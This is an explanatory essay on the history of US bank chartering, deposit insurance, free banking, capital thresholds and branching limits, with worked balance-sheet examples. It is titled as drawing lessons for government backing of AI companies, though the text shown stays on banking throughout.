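# Bank charters, deposit insurance and waves of bank failure in the United States, and what they suggest about government backing of AI companies

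## How US banks are founded, insured and closed

A US bank is a company that takes deposits, lends most of the money out, and operates under a government licence called a charter. American governments have issued charters since the 1780s. The states and the federal government have also decided where a bank may open offices, who repays its depositors if it fails, and who closes it. These rules have changed many times, and the industry has changed with them. The country had about 30,000 banks in 1921 and has fewer than 4,300 today. The history of banking shows what happens when a government licenses companies and then backs their debts. This is relevant to AI companies if lenders come to believe that Washington would not let the largest of them fail.

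### The balance sheet

A bank with $100 of assets, mostly loans with some bonds and cash, might have raised $95 from depositors and $5 from its owners. The owners' $5 is the bank's capital, or equity. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not cash held in a vault, so when the assets lose value, capital shrinks first.

| | At the start | Assets fall by 3 | Assets fall by 10 |
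|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Deposits owed | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Capital | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| Loss to the owners | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss to depositors or their insurer | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the bank's assets fall in value by 3, the owners lose 60 percent of their stake and the depositors lose nothing. If the assets fall by 10, the bank is insolvent, meaning its assets are worth less than its debts. The owners lose their 5 and, under current law, do not have to put in more. The depositors, or whoever has promised to repay them, lose the remaining 5.

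Insolvency is different from running out of cash. If only 10 of a bank's 100 in assets is cash and depositors ask for 15 at once, the bank cannot pay them even if it is solvent. An insolvent bank, meanwhile, can keep paying withdrawals as long as few depositors ask for their money. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) presents a small model in which an insolvent bank stays open because enough of its depositors are "sleepy", meaning that they leave their money where it is. Cash alone therefore does not determine when a bank closes, so somebody has to decide when to close it.

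Real failures look much like the example. Orrick's *Kansas-based bank closes and enters FDIC receivership* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a bank with $73 million of assets and about $69 million of deposits, which left at most 5 or 6 cents of capital per dollar of assets. Operating losses then eroded that capital. A bank can also fail without bad loans if it owes far more than its books show. Pulaski Savings Bank of Chicago failed in January 2025 after examiners found at least $20.7 million of customers' certificates of deposit missing from its main records. According to Orrick's *FDIC releases audit of causes and response to January 2025 community bank* (2026), those deposits had no matching assets and exceeded the bank's entire equity.

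### Charters, guarantees and closures

Several government agencies share the work of deciding whether to charter a bank, whether to guarantee its deposits, and when to close it.

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks and, since 2011, federally chartered thrifts (savings and loan associations, which long lent mainly for home mortgages).
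- State banking departments charter state banks and supervise them together with a federal agency.
- The Federal Reserve, the central bank that Congress created in 1913, lends to banks that are short of cash and supervises bank holding companies and the state banks that join it as members.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), created in 1933, insures deposits, winds up failed banks and supervises most state banks outside the Federal Reserve.
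- The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured thrifts from 1934 until Congress abolished it in 1989, after the thrift collapse had bankrupted it.

Since the Civil War, bank founders have been able to choose between a state and a federal charter. Jeon and Miller (2005), in *Has Deregulation Affected Births, Deaths, and Marriages in the U.S. Commercial Banking*, trace this dual system to an early American fear of concentrated financial power. State and federal officials both examine an applicant's proposed managers, business plan and, above all, capital, because the founders' money absorbs losses before depositors' money does.

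Deposit insurance is a legal promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. 24/7 Wall St.'s *United Fidelity Bank fails with $5.4B in deposits* (2026) gives the limit as $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category. A joint account falls in a separate category from an account in one name. Banks pay premiums into a fund. It held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to an FDIC report quoted by Crane Data, a money-market newsletter. That was 1.40 percent of insured deposits. The fund can cover many ordinary failures but not a general collapse. If it runs short, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury.

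The insurance limit splits the loss between the FDIC and large depositors. Suppose that in the example 75 of the 95 in deposits is under the limit and 20 is above it. The bank's assets have fallen to 90. The FDIC pays out the 75 and takes over those depositors' claim on the assets, while the large depositors still have a claim for their 20. The claims total 95 and the assets are worth 90, so the FDIC and the large depositors each recover about 95 cents on the dollar. The FDIC loses about 4 and the large depositors about 1, leaving aside the costs of the process.

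Those large depositors have a reason to read the bank's accounts. If they dislike what they find, they can withdraw their money or ask for higher interest. This pressure from creditors is called market discipline. Depositors under the limit have little reason to check, since they get their money back even if the bank fails. The owners can then take more risk without paying more for those deposits. Taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss is called moral hazard, and it is the standard objection to such guarantees. The standard defence is that depositors who feel safe don't all rush to withdraw their money.

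The authority that chartered a bank normally begins the process of closing it. On Friday, November 27, 2026, the Comptroller closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, and appointed the FDIC as receiver, to take over the failed bank and pay its creditors. First-Citizens Bank, of North Carolina, took substantially all the deposits and assets, and no depositor lost money, regardless of account size. Some of the 22 branches were to reopen under the new owner the next morning. The FDIC put the cost to the insurance fund at $1.83 billion, according to its announcement in The Highland County Press, *Indiana based United Fidelity Bank assets assumed by First-Citizens Bank*.

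Large depositors at a bank in LaGrange, Georgia, fared worse that May because the buyer took only the insured deposits, as Orrick's *FDIC oversees deposit transfer after Georgia regulator takes possession of state-chartered bank* (2026) reports. Uninsured depositors had to wait for a payment that would depend on what the FDIC could get for the assets it kept, according to American Banker's *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year* (2026). The legal insurance limit is therefore the minimum protection, and how much depositors lose above it depends on the deal the FDIC strikes with a buyer.

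These losses were large, at about a third of each bank's assets. United Fidelity had reported assets of $5.9 billion eight weeks before it closed, and its failure cost the fund 31 percent of that. The Georgia bank had $288 million of assets and an expected cost of $97 million, or 34 percent. *Smallest standalone bank in America fails* (Sanneh 2026) put the assets of Kentland Federal Savings and Loan at $3.7 million, and the estimated cost was $1.2 million, or 32 percent. Three cases are too few to generalize from, and the FDIC revises its estimates as it sells assets. Some of the loss may also come from the closure itself, since loans can be worth less outside the bank that made them. Still, compared with these losses, the fall of 10 in the example is mild and capital of 5 is very little.

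Regulators are supposed to step in earlier than that. Federal law classes a bank as "critically undercapitalized" when its capital drops to 2 percent of its assets, and officials may then close it while it is still solvent on paper. The example bank is just above that line after losing only 3.

### Failures, mergers and the number of banks

A bank fails when the authorities close it or arrange a takeover because it cannot safely continue operating. It merges when its owners sell it to another bank or combine it with one. In a voluntary closure, it pays off its depositors and hands back its charter. The events of that weekend must have looked like a merger to a customer of United Fidelity, but they count as a failure. Correia and colleagues count every receivership and other legal form of resolution as a failure. Jeon and Miller likewise count government-assisted mergers as failures and use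 "merger" only for deals that needed no help. They find that banks have usually disappeared through merger, except in the Great Depression.

Few of the banks that disappear today have failed. FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), which republishes the FDIC's counts, shows 4,487 insured institutions at the end of 2024 and 4,336 at the end of 2025, a drop of 151. Only two banks failed in 2025: Pulaski, with $49.5 million of assets, and Santa Anna National Bank of Texas, with $63.8 million. In the third quarter the count fell by 42 without any failure. Of those 42 banks, 38 merged with others and four sold themselves to institutions that the FDIC does not insure, a group that includes credit unions.

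By the third quarter of 2026 the number of banks had fallen to 4,205, and 39 were on the FDIC's list of problem institutions (EconoTimes, *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized*, 2026). Seven banks had failed by November 27, the most since 2017, when eight failed (EconoTimes, *Seven U.S. Banks Had Failed by Nov. 27, Highest Since 2017*, 2026). But counting failures gives Kentland the same weight as United Fidelity, which was about 1,600 times its size. The six failed banks other than United Fidelity had around $1.4 billion of assets between them, less than a quarter of United Fidelity's, based on the figures in Cameron's *United Fidelity Bank Collapse* (2026).

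Researchers compare years using the failure rate, which is the number of banks that fail in a year as a share of the banks in existence. It was about 0.04 percent in 2025 and about 0.16 percent in the first eleven months of 2026. In 2010, after the global financial crisis, 157 banks failed, by the count in KBRA's *Loan Quality, Consent Order Were Key Factors Behind the Second Bank Failure* (2026), which is a rate of about 2 percent. Far more banks, roughly 9,000, failed in the Depression. Long series need some care because the set of banks they cover can change. The series that Correia and colleagues plot from 1863 covers only national banks until 1934, because the records for state banks are patchy, and covers banks in the FDIC from 1935.

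The founding rate is the number of new banks per year. A new bank can spend more than it earns for as long as its founders' capital lasts. EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026) describes a national bank, established in 2026, that had $4.7 billion of assets by the middle of the year and was spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Robert DeYoung's work on banks founded since 1980, summarized by Jeon and Miller, found that new banks at first fail less often than established ones. After a few years, with the opening capital spent, they fail more often, and later the two rates converge. A year with many foundings can therefore lead to many failures some years later, even under ordinary economic conditions.

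### The rules since 1790

The table below covers only commercial banks. It leaves out thrifts and other savings institutions, of which the FDIC insured 521 at the end of 2025. The figures for the years before 1863 are the roughest.

| Period | Charter rule | Guarantee | Branching rule | Banks, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1837 | A separate act of the legislature for each bank | None in most states; New York from 1829, then a few others | Set charter by charter | A handful in 1790, 700 by the end |
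| 1837–63 | Free banking in more and more states: a charter for anyone who meets set conditions | A few state schemes | Differs by state | 700 to 1,500 |
| 1863–1913 | State or federal | National banknotes, but not deposits; some state deposit schemes from 1908 | In effect one office for national banks; states differ | 1,500 to 25,000 |
| 1914–33 | State or federal | Deposit schemes in eight states, all defunct by 1930 | State law decides; from 1927 national banks may branch in their home city if the state allows it | Peak of 30,000 in 1921, 14,000 by the end |
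| 1934–79 | State or federal; regulators may refuse if they see no need for another bank | Federal, with a limit that rises from $2,500 to $40,000 | Statewide, limited or none, depending on the state; none across state lines | 14,000 |
| 1980–94 | State or federal; easier entry in the 1980s | Federal, $100,000 | States relax their limits; holding companies buy banks in other states | 14,400 to 10,500 |
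| 1995–2007 | State or federal | Federal, $100,000 | Almost nationwide, under an act of 1994 | 9,900 to 7,300 |
| 2008 to now | State or federal; few new banks | Federal, $250,000 | Nationwide | 7,100 to 3,800 |

This table mostly doesn't show what caused the changes in it. The number of banks held steady for 45 years after federal insurance began, but insurance is only one of several possible causes. By 1934 the Depression had already removed thousands of the weakest banks, and regulators had begun to ration new charters. Comparing states can sometimes separate these causes where national totals cannot, because two neighbouring states often went through the same farm slump or panic under different banking laws.

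Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched in the late 1970s, studies the founding and failure rates of whole populations of organizations. Banks suit it unusually well because they are numerous, officials have recorded their openings and closings for more than 150 years, and the laws that govern them differ from state to state and year to year. Jeon and Miller counted 8,774 banks in the United States in 1998, compared with 8 domestic and 43 foreign banks in Canada. They note that in most industries newcomers are common and small, few of them last, and entries and exits rise and fall together. That last pattern fits poorly with textbook economics, in which firms enter profitable industries and leave unprofitable ones. Banking shows the same patterns, with the large difference that officials control both entry and exit. They turn some founders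 away and keep some failing banks going, so there are probably fewer entries and exits than an unregulated industry would have.

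## How charter rules decide which banks are founded

### One charter at a time

Until 1837, founding a chartered bank took an act of the state legislature. The founders had to convince legislators that the place needed another bank and that they were fit to run it, according to *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber, 1983). In return, the charter let the bank print its own banknotes, which were promises to pay the bearer in gold or silver coin and which people used as money. *Illinois Free Banking Experience* (Economopoulos, 1988) reports that a charter usually capped the notes at two or three times the owners' capital, and that it limited the owners' losses to what they had invested.

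The owners of existing banks wanted as few of these charters as possible, so would-be founders needed friends in the legislature or a trick to get one. In 1799 Aaron Burr got New York to charter a company to supply Manhattan with water. A clause let the company use its spare capital for other business, and it soon opened a bank. In 1812 New York's governor sent the legislature home for two months over allegations that the promoters of another bank had bribed its members, but the legislature approved the bank soon after it returned.

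### How a free bank worked

Michigan in 1837, and New York and Georgia in 1838, replaced the legislature's judgement with a list of conditions. By 1860, 18 states had passed such laws, though in seven of them hardly anyone used them. People called this free banking. The "free" referred to entry, since the banks still had plenty of rules to follow:

1. The founders raised a minimum amount of capital, between $25,000 and $100,000 depending on the state.
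2. They bought government bonds of the kinds that the law allowed and deposited them with a state official.
3. The official gave them banknotes in exchange. In most states the notes could equal the bonds' market value. Some states went by par, the face value printed on the bond.
4. The bank lent or spent the notes, and went on collecting the interest on its bonds.
5. Anyone holding a note could take it to the bank and demand coin at full value. If the bank refused even one person, the state closed it, sold the bonds and divided the money among the noteholders.

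Noteholders were therefore in much the same position as depositors today, except that they were protected by bonds instead of the FDIC's promise. But the bonds could fall in price. Most states' laws did not prevent founders from, for example, putting in $10 of coin and using the bank's own notes to pay for $100 of bonds.

| | At the start | Bonds fall by 5 percent | Bonds fall by 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
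| Bonds held by the state | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Coin at the bank | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Notes owed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | 10 | 5 | −20 |

The bank can still cover its notes if the bonds lose 5 percent of their value, but a 30 percent fall makes it insolvent, and noteholders who realize this will rush to redeem their notes. The first $10 of notes are redeemed in full, which uses up the coin. The state then sells the bonds for $70, and the holders of the other $90 get about 78 cents on the dollar. Free-bank owners were also personally liable up to the amount of their investment. If the state could collect that additional $10, the remaining noteholders would get 89 cents on the dollar.

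State officials could cause the same result without a run. When the value of a bank's bonds fell below the required backing for its notes, the law required officials to call in notes or demand more bonds. If the bank already owed more than it owned, its owners had little reason to put in more money.

### Fraud or falling bond prices

In the traditional story of free banking, a crooked "wildcat" banker set up in remote wildcat country, passed his notes off in a distant town and disappeared. Bank examiners supposedly found kegs of nails with a layer of coin on top. Rockoff (1974), in *The Free Banking Era*, took these stories seriously and found that whether such a fraud was profitable depended on how the state valued the bonds backing the notes.

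If a state hands out $100 of notes for bonds that cost $90 on the market, a founder can spend the notes, abandon the bank and keep $10, leaving the noteholders with the $90 of bonds. This is roughly what happened in Minnesota, where the state's railroad bonds had become almost worthless on the market. The official in charge kept accepting them at 95 percent of par because marking them down would have looked like repudiating the state's own debt. In Michigan in 1837, the law allowed founders to back notes with land mortgages valued at par. A founder could mortgage a worthless plot, get friends to certify that it was valuable, and collect notes for it. Michigan had also suspended the duty to pay out coin, so for a while noteholders could not test a bank by demanding coin for its notes.

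Rockoff extended the model to states where the bonds were worth slightly more than the notes. Suppose a founder pays $104 for bonds and gets $100 of notes. If the bank lasts a year, the bonds earn $6 in interest, and when the state closes the bank, the owners get back the $4 left after the notes are redeemed. They have made $6 on an investment of $4. Rockoff thought New Jersey's trouble in the early 1850s fitted this version of the model.

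He also had a good explanation for the remote locations. Refusing to pay one noteholder was enough to close a bank, so a banker who could not pay needed to be hard to reach. Each noteholder also had reason to let somebody else make the trip, knowing that after a closure everybody would get an equal share of the bond money in the state capital.

Rolnick and Weber used state auditors' reports to count free bank failures in four states. They called a closed bank a failure only if its noteholders got less than full value, which leaves out any losses to depositors. Of 709 free banks, 339 closed before the period ended, but only 104 failed, or 15 percent of those whose payouts they could trace. In New York, Wisconsin and Indiana, the average free bank lasted at least 6.3 years, and only 14 percent lasted less than a year. By a rough calculation, about 2 percent of the free banks in those three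 states failed per year. That is close to the failure rate of 2010, although today's definition would also count some banks that closed and paid their noteholders in full.

Economopoulos later applied the same method to Illinois, which had more free banks than any state except New York.

| State | Free banks | Closed | Failed | Failed, share of banks with known payouts | Estimated loss to noteholders | Loss per dollar of failed banks' notes |
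|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 | 34 | 8% | $597,000 | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 | 37 | 26% | $503,000 | 24 cents |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 | 24 | 31% | $374,000 | 11–15 cents |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 56% | $165,000 | 71 cents |
| Illinois, 1851–63 | 141 | 117 | 91 | 65% | $3.5 million | 32 cents |

Rolnick and Weber attributed the failures to falling bond prices, as in the worked example. According to Economopoulos's summary of their test, they could date 96 of the 104 failures, and 76 of those came while asset prices were falling sharply. Only 11 fitted the wildcat account and no other.

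Illinois looks like the worst case for free banking, but the timing of its bank failures suggests that open entry was not the main cause. Up to the end of 1860, 24 free banks had closed in the state and only 2 of them had failed, costing their noteholders about 8 cents on the dollar. The other 89 failures all came in 1861–63. In 1857 the state's bank commissioners had warned that Missouri bonds backed more than two-thirds of Illinois's notes. The price of southern states' bonds collapsed with the Civil War, and nearly every bank in the state lost money on them at the same time.

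Fraud may still have played some part. After the commissioners' warning, Illinois changed its law so that a bank got notes worth 90 percent of a bond's average price over the previous six months. If the average was $90 and the price had just dropped to $75, a founder could get $81 of notes for $75 of bonds. Founders could therefore profit from wildcat banking, but only after a sudden fall in bond prices. And only 26 percent of the banks that failed had operated for less than a year, while 35 percent had operated for more than three, which is longer than a banker planning to take the money and disappear would normally wait.

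The falling-price account explains more of the failures, but Rockoff's account better explains why Minnesota and Michigan did so much worse than New York under laws that looked similar. In both accounts, the damage came through the bonds. Michigan passed a second free-banking law in 1857 with much stricter collateral rules and just as much freedom of entry, and Rockoff found no sign of wildcat banks under it. Massachusetts was so strict, accepting only a few expensive bonds and valuing them low, that nobody opened a free bank there for eight years.

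Rockoff put noteholders' total losses through 1860 at $1.85 million, less than 2 percent inflation would have cost them in 1860 alone. Michigan accounted for more than half of that total, and its share may be too high. Rolnick and Weber found an 1839 report in which Michigan's commissioners expected all but two of the 20-odd free banks then in liquidation to cover their notes, though the commissioners may have been too trusting about the mortgages. But Rockoff's total stops just before the Illinois collapse, which cost nearly twice as much as all the losses he counted.

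Using county-level data, Jaremski and Rousseau found in *Banks, Free Banks, and U.S. Economic Growth* that free banks had little or no effect on economic growth, while banks with legislative charters seem to have had strong positive effects on manufacturing and the growth of towns. One possible reason is that free banks had to buy government bonds with money they might otherwise have lent locally. Another is that legislators, even though they granted some charters as favours, gave them to places that were about to grow anyway.

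### The line at 6,000 people

The national banking laws of 1863 and 1864 took the free-banking model to the federal level, with federal bonds in place of state ones. Anyone who met the conditions could get a charter, but the minimum capital requirement kept most people out. It was $50,000 in towns of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in towns of 6,000 to 50,000, and $200,000 in larger ones.

The charter rules required a fixed sum of capital at a bank's founding, whereas modern rules require a percentage of its assets. Once founded, a bank could grow as large as its depositors would allow, so the requirement acted as a barrier to entry. Sylla (1969) argued that this system gave many country bankers near-monopolies, leaving them free to charge high interest and restrict lending.

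Comparing towns with many banks to towns with few reveals almost nothing about whether keeping competitors away makes banks safer, because booming towns attract both more banks and more borrowers. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, avoided this problem by using the population threshold of 6,000. A town of 5,900 people was much like one of 6,100, but founding a national bank in the larger town required twice as much capital.

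Two details of the law make the comparison unusually clean. A town's legal population changed only when a new census came out, every ten years. The higher minimum also applied only to new banks, so a bank that had opened with $50,000 could keep operating with that amount however much its town grew. If existing banks behaved differently on the two sides of the line, the cause had to be the change in who might enter and compete with them.

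Carlson and colleagues combined the balance sheets of all national banks from 1867 to 1904 with the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. They compared towns that crossed the population line with towns that stayed just below it, using only towns that had been under the line at the previous census and already had at least one national bank. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880, so it counts as a low-barrier town for the 1870s and a high-barrier town for the 1880s, then drops out of the sample. The sample covers about 1,700 towns and 2,400 banks. More than 95 percent of the towns had only one or two national banks, so one new bank mattered a great deal.

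| Outcome over the next ten years | Effect of the higher minimum | Average in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Loan growth at existing banks | 12 to 15 percentage points lower | 27 percent |
| Share of existing banks that failed | 7 to 9 percentage points lower | 4 percent |
| Farm output per person in the county | $9 to $12 lower | $63 |
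| Farms per 1,000 people in the county | 11 to 12 fewer | 86 |
| Manufacturing capital per person in the county, after 1880 | $23 to $29 lower | $99 |

A higher barrier to entry meant fewer new banks, less lending, a poorer countryside and safer banks. Its effect on manufacturing was less consistent than its effect on farming. Counties with the higher barrier had less manufacturing capital, but it had no clear effect on factory output or the number of factories.

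The failure rate could fall by 8 points when the average was only 4 percent because the average covers the whole sample, including many towns far below the line. Near the line, existing banks in the low-barrier towns failed at well above the average rate, while those in the high-barrier towns hardly failed at all. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A 2019 draft by Carlson and colleagues put the effect at about 5 points.

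Existing banks reacted before any competitor arrived. Even in towns where no bank opened during the decade, lending grew by 14 to 18 points less above the line than below it, and the slowdown began as soon as the census results were out. Carlson and colleagues infer that bankers in the low-barrier towns were lending more to leave no room for a newcomer. These bankers also took more risk. They had less capital for each dollar of loans, and more of them ended up holding property seized from borrowers who had defaulted. Bankers with a protected local market had more future profit to lose if their bank failed, which gave them a reason to be careful.

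None of these banks had deposit insurance or a central bank behind them, so a guarantee cannot have caused the risk-taking. It is unclear from the data whether existing banks above the line relaxed because a new competitor was less likely or because any new competitor would be bigger.

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth**"*, reran the analysis for the Institute for Replication, which checks published social science. Apart from a small coding problem in the manufacturing results, they got the same numbers. They then varied some of the choices behind them:

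- When they added controls for growth in farming and manufacturing, the drop in new banks shrank to between 0.13 and 0.21 and mostly lost statistical significance. In one version this also cut the number of usable observations below the line from 441 to 142, so a weaker result was to be expected.
- When they removed the most extreme 1 percent of loan growth figures at each end, the effect on lending fell to between 7 and 11 points, and most of the estimates lost significance.
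- When they plotted only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves in place of straight lines, the jump in new banks at the line changed direction.

Calef and colleagues still judged the findings robust overall. That seems fair for entry and lending, though the exact figures deserve less confidence than the original paper might give them. The result on bank failures is the most important one here for stability. Calef and colleagues reproduced it exactly but did not put it through the same tests, so it is still unclear how well it would hold up.

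### Competing to hand out charters

Founders who could not raise the $50,000 required for a national charter in a small town could turn to state charters, which usually required less capital. In the 1890s the number of national banks rose from 3,484 to 3,731, while the number of state banks rose from 2,534 to 4,405, according to *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation* (White, 1982). Congress responded in 1900 by halving the minimum to $25,000 in places with fewer than 3,000 people. The states then cut their own requirements to keep banks from switching to national charters. This competition between federal and state governments helps explain why the country had 30,000 banks by 1921.

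For *Regulation in Crisis*, Quincy and Xu (2026) built a database of state banking laws and found that states raised their entry barriers during the boom of the 1920s and loosened them in the Depression. Governments are usually expected to get stricter after a crisis. The states with the most rural populations were the most likely to raise their barriers. Quincy and Xu's explanation is that local bankers and their allies want protection from newcomers in good times, but once a town's banks have failed, there are no bankers left to protect and people want a bank.

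Illinois provides direct evidence because changes to its banking laws required a referendum. Rural voters supported higher barriers in the 1920s but opposed them in the 1930s, especially in counties where many banks had failed.

During the Depression, banking also declined more in counties that had higher capital requirements beforehand, since replacing a failed bank cost more there. This complicates the lesson from the 6,000 line. A high minimum may well make each existing bank safer, but it slows the recovery when banks fail anyway, as thousands did in the early 1930s.

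### The near-halt after 2008

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) approved 116 new national banks in 1998 and a total of 25 from 2011 to 2024, according to its *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). A "de novo" bank is a newly chartered one.

| | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 138 | 116 |
| 2007 | 47 | 40 |
| 2010 | 15 | 9 |
| 2011–24, average per year | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
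| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

New state charters also became rare. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, counted both kinds of charter in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) and found that more than 100 new banks a year were formed before the financial crisis, but only seven in all of 2009–13. The table shows nine approvals in 2010 alone, but it includes institutions that take no deposits, and approved banks do not always open.

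National charters fell mainly because fewer founders applied, though officials also approved a smaller share of applications than before. Regulators may still be partly responsible for the drop in applications, because founders who expect a refusal won't spend money on applying. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who is trying to reverse the trend, says that for more than a decade regulators signalled that founders "need not apply" (OCC (2026)).

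The other possible cause of the fall in new banks is low interest rates. A bank makes much of its money by paying depositors less than the market rate. If the market rate is 5 percent and depositors accept 3 percent, the bank gains 2 percentage points. If the market rate is 0.25 percent, it can gain at most 0.25 points, because it can't easily charge people for keeping their savings. An established bank still earns income from older loans made at higher rates, but a new bank has no such loans. To separate the effects of regulation and low rates, Adams and Gramlich fitted a model of founders' decisions to data from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that low rates and a weak economy would have caused at least 75 percent of the fall even without any change in regulation.

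Later events give that estimate only mixed support. In 2009 the FDIC had lengthened the period of extra capital requirements and scrutiny for new banks from three years to seven, and in 2016 it went back to three. The change had little effect. The Comptroller approved one national bank in 2016, two in 2017 and three in 2018, which fits the view that regulation was not the main obstacle. But the Federal Reserve then raised its interest rate above 5 percent in 2023 and kept it there well into 2024, and the Comptroller approved two banks in 2023 and none in 2024. If low rates had been the main obstacle, founders should have come back in those years. They came back in 2025, when rates were falling and new officials had made it known that they wanted applications.

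The model may have been right about the years it covered but still be a poor guide to later ones, when regulators' reluctance seems to have mattered more. Foundings also depend on other things, such as mergers that leave a town's customers looking for a new bank.

### The charters of 2025 and 2026

In the 18 months to August 11, 2026, the Comptroller's office received 40 applications, and it decided many of them within 120 days of getting the complete file. The first full-service national bank in five years, apparently Erebor, also opened. But the rules for applicants became somewhat stricter in June, when the office announced that it would return incomplete applications unread and publish its refusals, as Hill (2026) reports in *OCC Warns Charter Hopefuls Against Incomplete Applications*.

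A bank that wants insured deposits needs the FDIC's approval as well as a charter, so a founder who satisfies one agency can still be held up by the other. That August the FDIC announced a new two-phase review of deposit insurance applications, meant to speed up decisions and encourage new banks, according to *OCC prioritizes de novo banks* (2026) from ICBA, the trade association of community banks.

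But many of the institutions now getting charters are national trust banks that look after customers' assets and may not take deposits or make loans. Most of the 18 applications in 2025 were for national trust charters, Banking Dive reports. The office conditionally approved five of these banks on a single day in December 2025, in addition to the roughly 60 it already supervised (OCC (2025)). Much of the demand comes from cryptocurrency firms. From early January to mid-June 2026, companies planning digital-asset services filed a dozen applications for national charters or conversions to them, according to Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters*.

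American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* links the applications to the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars), and to applicants' sense that officials may not stay this welcoming. Interest margins on loans have little to do with the decision to apply. Existing banks have objected, as they usually do when entry gets easier. ICBA opposed the applications of three crypto-focused firms, including a subsidiary of the payments company Stripe, and the Comptroller approved all three by late February (ICBA (2026)).

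So the 14 approvals in the first seven months of 2026 do not show a recovery in the old kind of founding, in which local businesspeople start a bank to take deposits and lend to their neighbours. Showing that would require a separate count of new full-service banks, including state-chartered ones.

### How risky new banks are

Regulators had a reason for their caution after 2008. The FDIC counted 1,042 banks founded between 2000 and 2008, and 133 of them (12.8 percent) had failed by September 2015, more than double the rate among small established banks. Many were only a few years old when the crisis came, the age at which DeYoung's research found new banks most fragile. Banks founded in a calmer decade would probably have failed less often.

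Those numbers also leave out the effect on existing banks. In the towns near the 6,000 line, the extra failures were among these banks, which had lent more freely because a new bank might open. A regulator who looks only at the failure rate of new banks would miss both that risk and the extra lending and farm output that came with it.

The trust banks of 2025 and 2026 hold no insured deposits, so if one failed, the insurance fund would not have to repay its customers. They would instead depend on the bank having kept their assets safe and separate from its own.

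## How branching limits and local competition decide which banks survive

### One bank, one office

In many states, a charter allowed a bank to open only one office, and a bank with a single office is called a unit bank. Carlson and Mitchener (2005), in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, count 29,715 banks and only 1,281 branches in the United States in 1920.

Part of the reason was legal. A state could not give its banks the right to open offices in another state, and the federal law of 1864 did not mention branches, which Comptrollers took to mean that national banks could not open any. Each state set its own rules for branches within its borders. California allowed them anywhere in the state. Louisiana allowed two, in the bank's home parish. New York allowed any number, but only in the bank's home city and only if that city had more than 50,000 people. West Virginia's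 law permitted branches, but its banking commissioner turned down every application.

Unit-bank owners were the strongest opponents of branching. In 1923 the bankers' associations of Kansas, Missouri and Pennsylvania came out against it, according to *Vive la Résistance* (Marquis and Lounsbury, 2007). In 1930 unit bankers founded a national lobby, the Independent Bankers Association, now the ICBA. A survey in the mid-1930s found that 90 percent of unit-bank executives in Nebraska opposed branching.

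In public they argued that a branch would collect a town's savings and lend them out in the city, and that its manager would not know the local borrowers. Many voters and some officials agreed. Charles Dawes, Comptroller around 1900, disliked the idea of a bank run by an "agent acting at a distance under delegated authority". But his successor, William Ridgely, thought branch banking was cheaper, better managed and better for customers.

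The unit bankers also opposed branching out of self-interest, because a city bank that opened a branch in their town would probably lend at lower rates than they did. In their 1942 history of the dispute, Chapman and Westerfield thought that this was the real motive and that the talk of monopoly was a cover for the bankers' own local monopolies. Their view fits what Quincy and Xu found about the entry barriers of the 1920s, which rural bankers and their allies also supported while times were good.

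These laws produced many very small banks. Kansas alone had more than 1,000 of them in the 1920s. Nationwide, the average state bank had about $1.3 million in loans and investments in 1926, and the average national bank had $2.4 million. Most of a rural bank's borrowers lived within a few miles of each other and sold the same few crops.

### Two towns and one bad harvest

Suppose farmers in one town grow wheat and farmers in another keep dairy cows. Under a unit-banking law, each town has its own bank, with 100 in assets, 90 in deposits and 10 in capital. If the state allows branches, a single bank might serve both towns, with 200 in assets, 180 in deposits and 20 in capital. Then the wheat harvest fails, and loans in the wheat town lose 15 in value.

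| Capital left | Unit bank, wheat town | Unit bank, dairy town | One bank with a branch in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wheat town loses 15 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Both towns lose 15 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Wheat town loses 25 | −15 | 10 | −5 |

The wheat town's unit bank is insolvent. The bank with two branches started with the same capital for each dollar of assets and has lost most of that capital, but it survives because profits and capital from the dairy town have covered its losses in the wheat town.

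How much this helps depends on how often the two towns have bad years together. Suppose each town has a bad year, which costs its bank 15, about once in ten years. A unit bank has a 10 percent chance of failing in any given year. If the towns' bad years are unrelated, the chance that both have one in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, so the branching bank has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the correlation between their bad years is 0.5, that chance rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 percent. If the towns always have bad years together, the branching bank is as likely to fail as a unit bank, and when it fails both towns lose their bank.

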